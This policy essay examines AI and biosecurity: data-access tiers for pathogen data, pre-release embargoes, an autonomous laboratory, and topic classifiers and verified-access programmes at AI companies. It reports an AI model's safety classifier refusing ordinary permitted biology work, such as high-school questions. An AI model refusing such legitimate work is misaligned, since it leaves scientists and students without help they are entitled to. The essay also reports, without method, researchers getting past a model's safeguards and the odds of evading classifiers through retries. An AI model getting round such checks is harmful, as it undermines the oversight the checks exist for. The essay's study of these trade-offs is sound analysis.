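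More than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological models, have signed Responsible AI x Biodesign, a voluntary statement that commits them to evaluating their systems for safety and security problems before release. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) calls the statement "a crucial first step". But the statement did not define the dangerous capabilities, which makes it hard to show that a signatory has broken the commitment. Researchers who proposed data controls in 2026 also warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, Axios reports.

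### The Johns Hopkins proposal

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* asks Congress to make some of this compulsory through a narrow law. Under its three main provisions, the government would develop standards for evaluating models, extend federal dual-use oversight to computational research and to the private sector, and set up a process for deciding whether to restrict some sensitive biological datasets to approved users.

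Extending oversight to companies would close the gap in grant-based review. It would also remove an incentive to move risky work from a university to a company. However, the brief proposal does not specify who would review a private developer's model or how large the penalties would be.

In its earlier submission, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed scrutinizing any biological model whose developer claims it has a capability of concern, whose training data are highly sensitive, or whose training used more than 10²³ computing operations. If a developer said nothing about a dangerous capability, the training data could still bring the model under review. A small model trained on sensitive data would also qualify, even if it fell below the computing threshold. The Center expects this threshold to need regular revision, because better chips and methods reduce the computing power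 needed for a given level of ability.

Models that qualify would go through a paper assessment or a standard set of tests. The government or an outside organisation could supply the tests so that laboratories would not each have to design their own. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wants tools that can check what data a model was trained on. Without them, a reviewer has to rely on what the developer reports.

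### The period before release

Reviewing a model after training but before release avoids the worst of Collingridge's dilemma, because people can examine the finished model and still control it. Trump and colleagues call this period the "embargo window". They want a written record of which capability caused concern, who was invited to examine it, and what evidence would allow the release to go ahead.

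While the developer delayed release, DNA companies might use early access to the model to update their screening software, and public-health laboratories might use it to check their diagnostic tests. The Microsoft group similarly held back its paper until the makers of screening software had improved their products. The delay would end when the agreed work was finished. A White House order of June 2026 created a voluntary channel for developers to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. The order concerns cybersecurity, and Trump and colleagues doubt that 30 days would be enough in biology, where assessing a model may take weeks or months.

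Trump and colleagues also warn that an embargo could become "a moat, a liability shield" or a way to make important decisions in private. If the developer alone chooses who gets early access, it can favour its customers and present this as a safety measure. They therefore want independent auditors, public criteria and participants from outside the developer's country. Even with these protections, an embargo helps only if defenders can fix something in the time available. DNA-screening software can be updated fairly quickly, but a new vaccine takes far longer.

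### Leaving viral data out of training

Some developers, including the teams behind ESM3 and Evo 2, have tried to prevent dangerous capabilities from arising by leaving certain viral data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. Iraola Iribarren, in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, reports that they did so partly to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

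The exclusions made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viral proteins, without much loss of ability on other proteins. They also left Evo 2 poor at predicting the effects of changes in the genomes of human viruses. These results come from computer benchmarks, which do not measure how much harder either model would be to misuse. They suggest, however, that developers can weaken a model's knowledge of one area without ruining the rest.

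Removing the data hinders virologists, who might want the same predictions to design a vaccine. It may also give only temporary protection once a model's weights are open, because other people can train the model further.

Each developer currently decides alone which data to exclude from training. Pannu told Axios that developers have to make their best guess because they have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks. One may exclude too much and hold back useful research, while another may exclude nothing. The Stanford team that designed the phages also supports leaving out sensitive viral sequences, and believes that existing safety frameworks can be adapted to AI-designed genomes.

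The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives governments a further reason to pay attention to data. The report assessed how AI tools might help at each stage of biological engineering: designing, building, testing and learning from the results. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance*, it identified the availability of data as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do. A large new dataset linking viral genes to their effects could therefore give officials some warning before anyone trains a model on it, and the dataset itself could be something for them to control.

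### Biosecurity Data Levels

The best-developed plan for controlling such data began at a meeting in Monterey, California, in February 2025. The meeting marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed how to use the new technique of recombinant DNA safely. Participants wrote appeals called entreaties, each of which needed the endorsement of at least 10% of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. More than 100 researchers endorsed an entreaty to prevent the use of AI for purposes such as bioweapons development, including through controls on access to data.

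A year later, 12 researchers set out a more specific proposal in *Science*. News reports tended to merge the two documents. Iraola Iribarren described an open letter in which more than 100 researchers called for safeguards, and Axios reported that more than 100 had endorsed the framework. However, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) write in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that the larger group endorsed the earlier appeal, and that their own proposal expands on it. The 100 signatures are therefore good evidence of support for controlling some data, but not of support for any particular set of rules.

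The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework, described in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts pathogen data into five levels according to what an AI model might learn from them. The name recalls the biosafety levels used in laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main restrictions |
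|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though the provider may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with usage logs, limits on downloads and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Checks on users' identity, hardware security keys and hidden watermarks that help to trace leaks |
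| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, and work inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Traits that make variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural forms | Screening before access, and further identity and tracking checks inside the secure environment |

A plain genetic sequence from an animal virus would usually belong in BDL-1. The same sequence with laboratory measurements of what its parts do would belong in a higher level, because a model could learn from the measurements how the virus behaves. The scientist in the Lassa vaccine case wanted to know about the virus's genetic diversity. New Lassa sequences would probably be in BDL-1, so the scientist would have to record a purpose but would not need approval for each use.

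In the secure environments for BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers bring their software to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already work this way with medical records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Researchers could train AI models inside these environments but could not take away the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this arrangement works for very large training runs.

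The framework would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw data that are already public. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear classification rules for all scientists, whoever funds them. A principal investigator would classify a project's data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the decision within a guaranteed time. The Board would examine the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress did not act, NIH could introduce a version for its own grant holders.

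Much of this design responds to faults in earlier oversight. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise systems in which funders judge the research they pay for, and rules that bind only people with government grants. They also criticise dual-use policies that ask scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because the phrase is too vague for consistent decisions. For now, their own framework has the same weakness, since its definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They call these categories preliminary and expect the Board to replace them with objective rules that specify families of viruses, types of data and quantities.

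The framework also assumes that a model needs data closely related to a given ability, and that measurements of what viruses do are especially important. Both assumptions may prove wrong. Some models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce. Trump and colleagues suggest that large collections of data from unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from ordinary sequences.

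### Open science, unclear boundaries and small laboratories

Biologists have good reason to distrust restrictions on data. Public databases let scientists check each other's work and use results they couldn't afford to produce themselves. NIH already makes researchers apply for some human genetic data, and its committees can take months to reach decisions that applicants sometimes find arbitrary. A similar system for viral data, though meant to prevent disease, could delay research on the same diseases.

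*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the framework would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when scientists around the world needed data on a new human virus. Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this problem, since they would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But someone would first have to recognise the outbreak and apply the exemption, and officials know least in the first few weeks. The exemption also would not cover earlier research on related viruses, which may be what vaccine designers need most. An automatic exemption that officials could later withdraw would be safer than one they had to approve.

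Supporters reply that controlled data can still be useful. Many scientists try to make their data "FAIR" (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), and the National Academies point out that FAIR data can have access controls. In a memo, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) argues that a federal system with different levels of access would let the government safely combine datasets that are now scattered. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* likewise presents secure, tiered data sharing as something that can benefit both research and security. These arguments are most convincing for data that nobody shares at present, and they offer little to scientists whose fields already publish everything.

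Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that a small restriction on data could replace a larger restriction on models, which might appeal to supporters of open software. If the most sensitive data are hard to obtain, developers can publish their models with less worry about what other people will add to them.

Jaime Yassif of NTI describes how narrowly data could be restricted as a key open question. Managed access might cover only data linked to human pathogens, or it might have to include much more. A narrow rule would leave most biologists unaffected but could miss data that turn out to be dangerous in combination. Pannu and colleagues sensibly ask for "a scalpel rather than an ax", but following that advice requires knowing which data to restrict. Researchers could learn some of this by training the same model with and without a particular dataset, but few have done so.

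Small laboratories may find even narrow rules expensive. A large company can afford security staff, special hardware and a legal team, while a three-person university group may abandon a project because it cannot afford them. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure platform, with users paying fees towards its running costs. If the government supplied standard tests, small developers would not have to design their own safety evaluations.

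This would help American laboratories if Congress provided the money. It would do less for a laboratory in Nigeria studying Lassa fever, which might have to prove its identity to a foreign provider and pay for access to data on a disease that kills people nearby. The framework acknowledges that it will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Those countries are more likely to agree if their scientists can use the data on fair terms.

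Data controls would also not address other routes to harm, including models that already exist. *From prompts to genomes* therefore argues for safeguards at several stages, from testing models before release to screening DNA orders.

### A typed request and a finished experiment

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, combines several of these stages. Its developers described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the experiment and have machines carry it out.

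An earlier version of *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents plan and run experiments. One agent drafts a procedure with help from another that searches the literature, and a third checks which materials are in stock. Other agents turn the procedure into code, run it on the laboratory's instruments and report the results. If the results fall short of the user's goal, the agents propose changes and try again. In one demonstration, the system tested DNA samples and reached the same conclusions as people doing the work by hand.

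The most complicated demonstration took 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back accurately, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. In the United States, Ginkgo Bioworks has offered a similar experience on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how the company invited people at a conference to type in suggestions for experiments, and its automated laboratory was running dozens of them that afternoon.

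AutoDNA still depends on people. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals. They show that a person can now request an experiment without knowing how to do it, but not that a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

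The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worries that users of such a system are "not in the loop" once it is running. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, accepts that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, including steps that a person must authorise and a way to pause experiments. AutoDNA already tests its code in a simulation before running it, which can catch mistakes such as measuring an empty instrument but cannot show whether the experiment is a good idea. James Zou, who wrote a commentary on the paper, therefore wants someone to screen proposed experiments before they begin.

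It is hard to find an existing reviewer who would check each request sent to an automated laboratory. A funding agency might approve building the laboratory but would not see the requests typed into it months later. A university committee reviews projects by the university's own scientists, and the user might work somewhere else. A journal would learn about an experiment only if someone tried to publish it, and a DNA synthesis company would see only what the laboratory ordered. The developer of the underlying language model might see the instructions, but several AI agents divide the work, so each exchange could look routine.

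American policy would not apply to AutoDNA, which is in China. If a similar laboratory opened in the United States, the July 2026 policy would treat its experiments as laboratory research, because they would no longer be purely computational. A user with a federal grant would have to assess the project as usual. But if neither the user nor the company running the laboratory received federal money, the policy would only encourage them to arrange a review. The policy would not require the company to read the request, even though it would be the only organisation able to see the whole request before the machines started.

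## Withholding by topic: classifiers, refusals and weaker substitute models

A company that hosts its own language model receives more requests than its staff can read. It therefore decides in advance which topics the model should avoid and trains software to recognise them in the text of the conversation.

### From a capability threshold to a blocked request

A company first sets out, in a safety framework, how capable a model can become before it needs stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets safeguards for two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Once a model crosses the lower one, for known weapons, Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests, exempts some trusted users from them, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and protects the model's parameters from theft. Once a model crosses the higher one, for new weapons that could do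 at least as much harm as COVID-19, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests. The baseline for the higher threshold is what a team could do with the best AI systems of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as competitors' models improve.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to require. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its protections. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* lists protections such as training models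 to refuse harmful requests, running detection systems at all times, and asking experts in biological threats to attack the whole system. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar, with thresholds called critical capability levels.

These frameworks explain when a company will add restrictions, but not which biology questions a model will answer. The thresholds also don't fully determine the company's decision. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's use in biology even though it had judged that the underlying model fell short of the higher threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

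Anthropic had also revised the wording of that threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the launch. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it might help someone develop a weapon. thezvi also predicts that companies will relax a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and act early on a model that seems dangerous but falls technically short of one. Fable 5 fits the second prediction. Anthropic erred towards caution, but someone reading only the policy's text would not have expected a block on almost all of biology.

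Staff next turn the policy into written rules. Anthropic calls the rules for its biology classifier a "constitution", and they separate content the model may handle from content it may not. The company uses the rules to produce training data that teaches the classifier this distinction. The classifier can then judge requests that nobody anticipated, but it may miss harmful content of kinds that the training data doesn't cover.

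A classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Anthropic accepts more false positives to reduce false negatives. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is mostly about cybersecurity, describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any of the company's earlier launches. It also limits the damage from minor failures, because a person who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material.

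*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Anthropic's two-stage screening for cybersecurity risks on Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model examines whatever the probe flags. The screening covers everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a biology classifier works in the same way, it could block a scientist's innocent question because of an attached paper.

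A system that blocks a request can refuse to answer or fall back to a less capable model. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 falls back automatically and the user sees which model replied. Businesses that connect their software directly to the model get a refusal with a reason by default, and must turn the fallback on themselves. A person who gets a refusal can try another model, but an automated job may stop.

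### The launch of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Until then it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

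In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes to a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialist protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The result was promising for medicine, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

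These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted restrictions on advanced biology. Its decision to block elementary questions as well had more to do with speed. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The crude block let programmers and other customers use the model immediately, but much of the burden fell on biologists.

Anthropic reported that fallbacks of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average is a poor guide to how often biologists encounter them, because a small group of users could have a fallback in almost every session without raising the average much.

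Around the time of the launch, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test and reported the results in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Fable 5's classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 in virology, nine of 15 in college chemistry and eight of 15 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

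With so few questions, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, and the test used only one program, Claude Code, at one point in time. But 15 blocks out of 15 are hard to attribute to chance, and Anthropic had acknowledged that it was blocking most of the subject. In this test, blocked questions produced errors with no substitute answer, and seconds0 warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared between several agents.

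The original rules applied to the public for about 40 days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its biology block still in place.

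Users complained about over-blocking throughout. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that it became a running joke and that some sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). These reports show that the problem was real and commercially awkward, but not how common it was.

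### The August revision and later models

By 7 August Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, help with biology coursework and give doctors more support with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

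Anthropic has used the 85% figure for two different reductions. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. On 1 September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, a working virologist might have noticed no improvement.

By August the substitute model for Fable 5's blocked requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the new model beat Opus 4.8 on all of the company's life-science evaluations and scored 10.2 percentage points higher on an internal organic chemistry test. A scientist whose question was still blocked would therefore probably have received a better answer in August than in June. But Opus 5 has restrictions of its own, because Anthropic treats it as having reached the lower of the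 company's two weapons thresholds and gives it the same protections as Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, as its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms. Questions about life-science research and development still went to Opus models unless the user had been admitted to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Opus 5.5 then brought stronger restrictions to the Opus range too. Its users could see a notice explaining that the model was more capable and therefore had stronger safeguards, which sometimes flagged work close to biological research. If this continues, scientists without verified access will face tighter restrictions on each new model, including the ones that used to serve as substitutes.

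### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Malicious requests are presumably a tiny fraction of all biology questions, so even an accurate classifier will be wrong most of the times it blocks one. In an invented example, an AI system receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 20 are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will block 19 malicious requests and about 10,000 that are not.

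- Malicious requests stopped: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Legitimate requests blocked: 0.01 × 999,980 ≈ 10,000

Only about 0.2% of the blocked requests are malicious, so the classifier blocks roughly 526 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 19 malicious requests would have caused and how much the 10,000 legitimate users lost. A fallback model reduces that loss because those users still get some answer.

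The table shows what could happen if the developer changed the classifier.

| Classifier | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Malicious requests missed, out of 20 | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 1% | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Much broader | 100% | 10% | 0 | About 100,000 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 95% | 0.15% | 1 | About 1,500 |
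| More lenient | 80% | 0.15% | 4 | About 1,500 |

The last two classifiers both cut false alarms by 85%, and legitimate users could not tell them apart. The first of the two is better than the original, but the other reduces false alarms by letting through four times as many malicious requests.

Anthropic's August post does not make clear which of these the real change resembles. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The post does not give the full text of the rules or the share of harmful requests the classifier missed before or after the change. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the model has become more convenient, but they have to take Anthropic's word that it is still about as safe.

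There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since an attacker might learn from detailed rules which requests are blocked. Anthropic redacted parts of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers an earlier set of protections, to withhold proprietary details, unfinished analysis and information that could help attackers. The case for withholding an overall rate of missed requests is weaker, because that figure would reveal much less.

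Such a rate would still need careful interpretation, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, five attempts would give an attacker about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each failure and the company may notice the pattern and close the account. A test that scores requests one at a time will not measure either effect.

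A classifier also screens only the requests that pass through it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not screen any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic disclosed the failure in an August 2026 risk report. Measuring the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed it, and thezvi agrees with the company that the main worry is what the failure implies about other mistakes of the same kind.

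Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes notable cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This offers only limited reassurance, because Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three months of that period and the company can report only what it detects.

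### When another model will answer

*Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on bede.im by Joshua Quick and Bede Constantinides, compares a refusal with other models' responses. Clinical metagenomics identifies the microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing all the genetic material in it, and human DNA can obscure the microbial DNA. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote a question about how one method of removing the human DNA works, and the two researchers put it to two Claude models and four leading open-weight models.

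Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and Quick gave its answer 75%. The open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its effort setting. DeepSeek produced one of the two best answers in less than four minutes for five cents, while Opus 5's answer cost $2.15. The whole comparison cost $4.59.

The comparison used one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. The post does not mention any attempt to hide which model had produced which answer. The open-weight models beat Opus 5 only at their maximum effort setting, which the researchers did not use for Opus 5. When every model was set to "high", one open-weight model matched Opus 5 and the other three did slightly worse. The comparison shows that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a question about a diagnostic method when good answers were available elsewhere for a few cents,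 but it cannot show how often Opus 5.5 refuses reasonable questions or which model is best at biology.

Critics of refusals can argue that if a blocked user can switch to an open-weight model, the block protects nobody and the developer loses a customer. The developer may also lose the chance to monitor a dangerous user. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests, but nobody can monitor a model that someone runs on a private computer. This is a reason to prefer a fallback to a weaker model over a refusal, since a user who accepts the weaker answer stays on a system that the company can monitor.

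Anthropic defended itself with a similar argument after Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It tested other models, found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws, and concluded that the bypass had exposed no unique abilities. Its draft scale for rating such bypasses gives a low score for capability gain when widely available tools can do the same thing. By that standard, withholding the metagenomics answer achieved very little.

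Supporters of restrictions can reply that one answer is a poor measure of what a model adds. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. A substitute may match it on a single question but fall behind over weeks of work, when each mistake can spoil later steps. The conversations from the Active Site trial support this somewhat, since bad advice from older models may have been one reason novices failed in the laboratory. thezvi adds that help matters even to a group that could eventually succeed alone, because it makes the work much easier.

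Delay can be useful too. If open-weight models reach Fable 5's level in a year, restricting Fable 5 gains at most a year, which DNA companies could use to improve their screening. Legitimate researchers would go without the best available help during that time.

The objection that users will switch to other models is therefore strong for coursework, diagnostics and ordinary laboratory methods, where those models already do well, but much weaker for long and difficult design projects on the most capable model. Restricting by topic reflects this difference poorly, because virology is restricted on Fable 5 whether the user has one question or a year's work to do.

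## Withholding by user: verified access for professional biologists

In defending its biology restrictions, Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A vaccine maker who asks how to grow the pathogen more reliably might use the same words as someone who plans to release it. A classifier that reads only the request has to treat both alike, however well its developer trains it. Some developers have therefore begun to check who is asking.

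The invented example of a classifier that blocked 19 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones illustrates the possible gain from verified access. Suppose 8,000 of those legitimate requests and one of the malicious ones came from people who could pass a check on their identity and work. Exempting these people would restore 8,000 answers and let through one more malicious request. The more lenient classifier in the same example restored about 8,500 answers but let through three more malicious requests.

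Verified access works only if attackers find the check much harder to pass than biologists do. The calculation also overstates the benefit of verification because it counts every malicious request as equally dangerous. An attacker who passes the check probably has training and a laboratory, and could do more with an answer than a novice could.

### Anthropic's programme

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of Fable 5's safeguards lifted, to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. It promised a broader programme later. By the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the company had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which gives life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

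These safeguards are meant to allow professional research and development. Anthropic keeps all its other safeguards in place for users in the programme, such as virologists.

Looser safeguards may matter more to a biologist than the newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing protein binders. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% when Anthropic ran it without safeguards, above Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. On a broader test of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes that gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Many scientists would hardly notice such a small difference, but the safeguards would noticeably affect a protein designer whose requests all fall in the restricted area.

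Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated checks on requests and answers stored in the customer's own cloud systems. By default, the customer does any human review, not Anthropic. Until the system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

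The US government helped develop the LSVP and enrol its first participants. Anthropic did not say in September whether officials vet applicants, supply information about them or only helped set the rules. The distinction matters because a government can search criminal and intelligence records that a company cannot.

In September, only a selected set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the government to add more partners in the US and abroad. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply for access through the LSVP. Anthropic describes the users only as "a set of vetted organizations" and does not say whether any are outside the United States.

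Biology may not be the main reason for the slow expansion abroad. Before launching Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join its cybersecurity project. After the June export controls, it restored access to Mythos 5 first for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

### OpenAI's programmes and Google's

OpenAI has separate programmes for its general models and its specialist biology model. An organisation that wants to use the general models for biology can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, giving details of itself and its proposed uses. A member of staff reviews each submission for GPT-Rosalind, the specialist model, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. The special access programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers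 their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

OpenAI also launched GPT-Rosalind in only one country, offering it in April as a preview to qualified customers in the United States, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), organisations had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research, and maintaining strong security and governance. Taken literally, the health condition could exclude a plant pathologist. OpenAI's *Rosalind* now advertises expanded access for eligible organisations.

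OpenAI also pays for some vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind through a biodefence programme, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. The programme supports work on early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, and admits government partners.

On its application pages, OpenAI mostly asks about the organisation, while Anthropic refers to vetting individuals as well. Approving a company with 500 employees does not identify which of them is using the tool. A single level of approval also suits some users badly. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, depending on their work. A biology programme could similarly distinguish a drug company that needs help with protein design from a laboratory that grows live viruses.

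Google has asked scientists to apply for some of its tools, though not mainly for biosecurity reasons. Since November 2024, academics have been able to request AlphaFold 3's parameters for non-commercial use. In 2025, research organisations could apply to test Google's AI co-scientist, an agent that proposes hypotheses. Neither arrangement let a vetted biologist lift the restrictions on a general model, and a ban on commercial use does little to identify an attacker. Both arrangements are closer to ordinary licensing and product testing than to the LSVP.

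### Managed access to biological design tools

A company that hosts a language model on its own computers can start verifying users without changing how they reach the model. To verify theirs, makers of downloadable biological design tools would have to start hosting the tools or send them only to approved people who promise not to pass them on. Only hosting would allow the continuing oversight that NTI counts among the benefits of managed access.

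A small academic group can hardly run its own identity checks. A shared host could run them for many groups, much as IBBIS judges applicants for the data withheld from the Microsoft study. A scientist could then apply once for access to dozens of tools. But a mistaken refusal would shut that scientist out of all of them, so the host would need a good appeal process. One possible model is the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal, which includes appeals to an independent body.

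Managed access would do little to restrict tools that are already public. It would be most useful for a new tool with a clearly dangerous capability, because few legitimate users would yet depend on it and nobody outside the developer would have a copy.

### Approval to handle dangerous pathogens

For more than 20 years the United States has checked individual scientists before they handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory registers with the government and appoints an official responsible for compliance. The FBI then checks each person who needs access against criminal, immigration and other records. Federal law fixes the grounds for exclusion, which include being a fugitive from justice. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is trustworthy, and continue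 to do so after access begins.

| Question | Approval to handle listed pathogens | Verified access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the person? | The FBI checks each individual | Anthropic vets individuals and organisations, while OpenAI's applications centre on organisations |
| Where do they work? | The laboratory must register and accept inspections | OpenAI admits eligible institutions, and its special access programme also requires a service agreement |
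| What is the purpose? | The laboratory declares which agents it holds and what work it plans | OpenAI asks about proposed uses, and Anthropic opens professional research and development |
| Who oversees the work? | A responsible official, under written safety and security plans | OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, and Anthropic is giving customers the main role in human review |
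| Can they appeal? | Yes, in writing to the government | OpenAI tells unsuccessful GPT-Rosalind applicants that they may be eligible later |
| How does access end? | Approval expires, or the government suspends or revokes it | A company that hosts its model can close the account |

Letting refused applicants be considered later does not give them an appeal, because nobody has to review the original decision. By contrast, a scientist whom the FBI confuses with someone else can contest the mistake. An AI company could cheaply offer the same protection by giving a reason for each refusal and, on request, having a different person review the decision.

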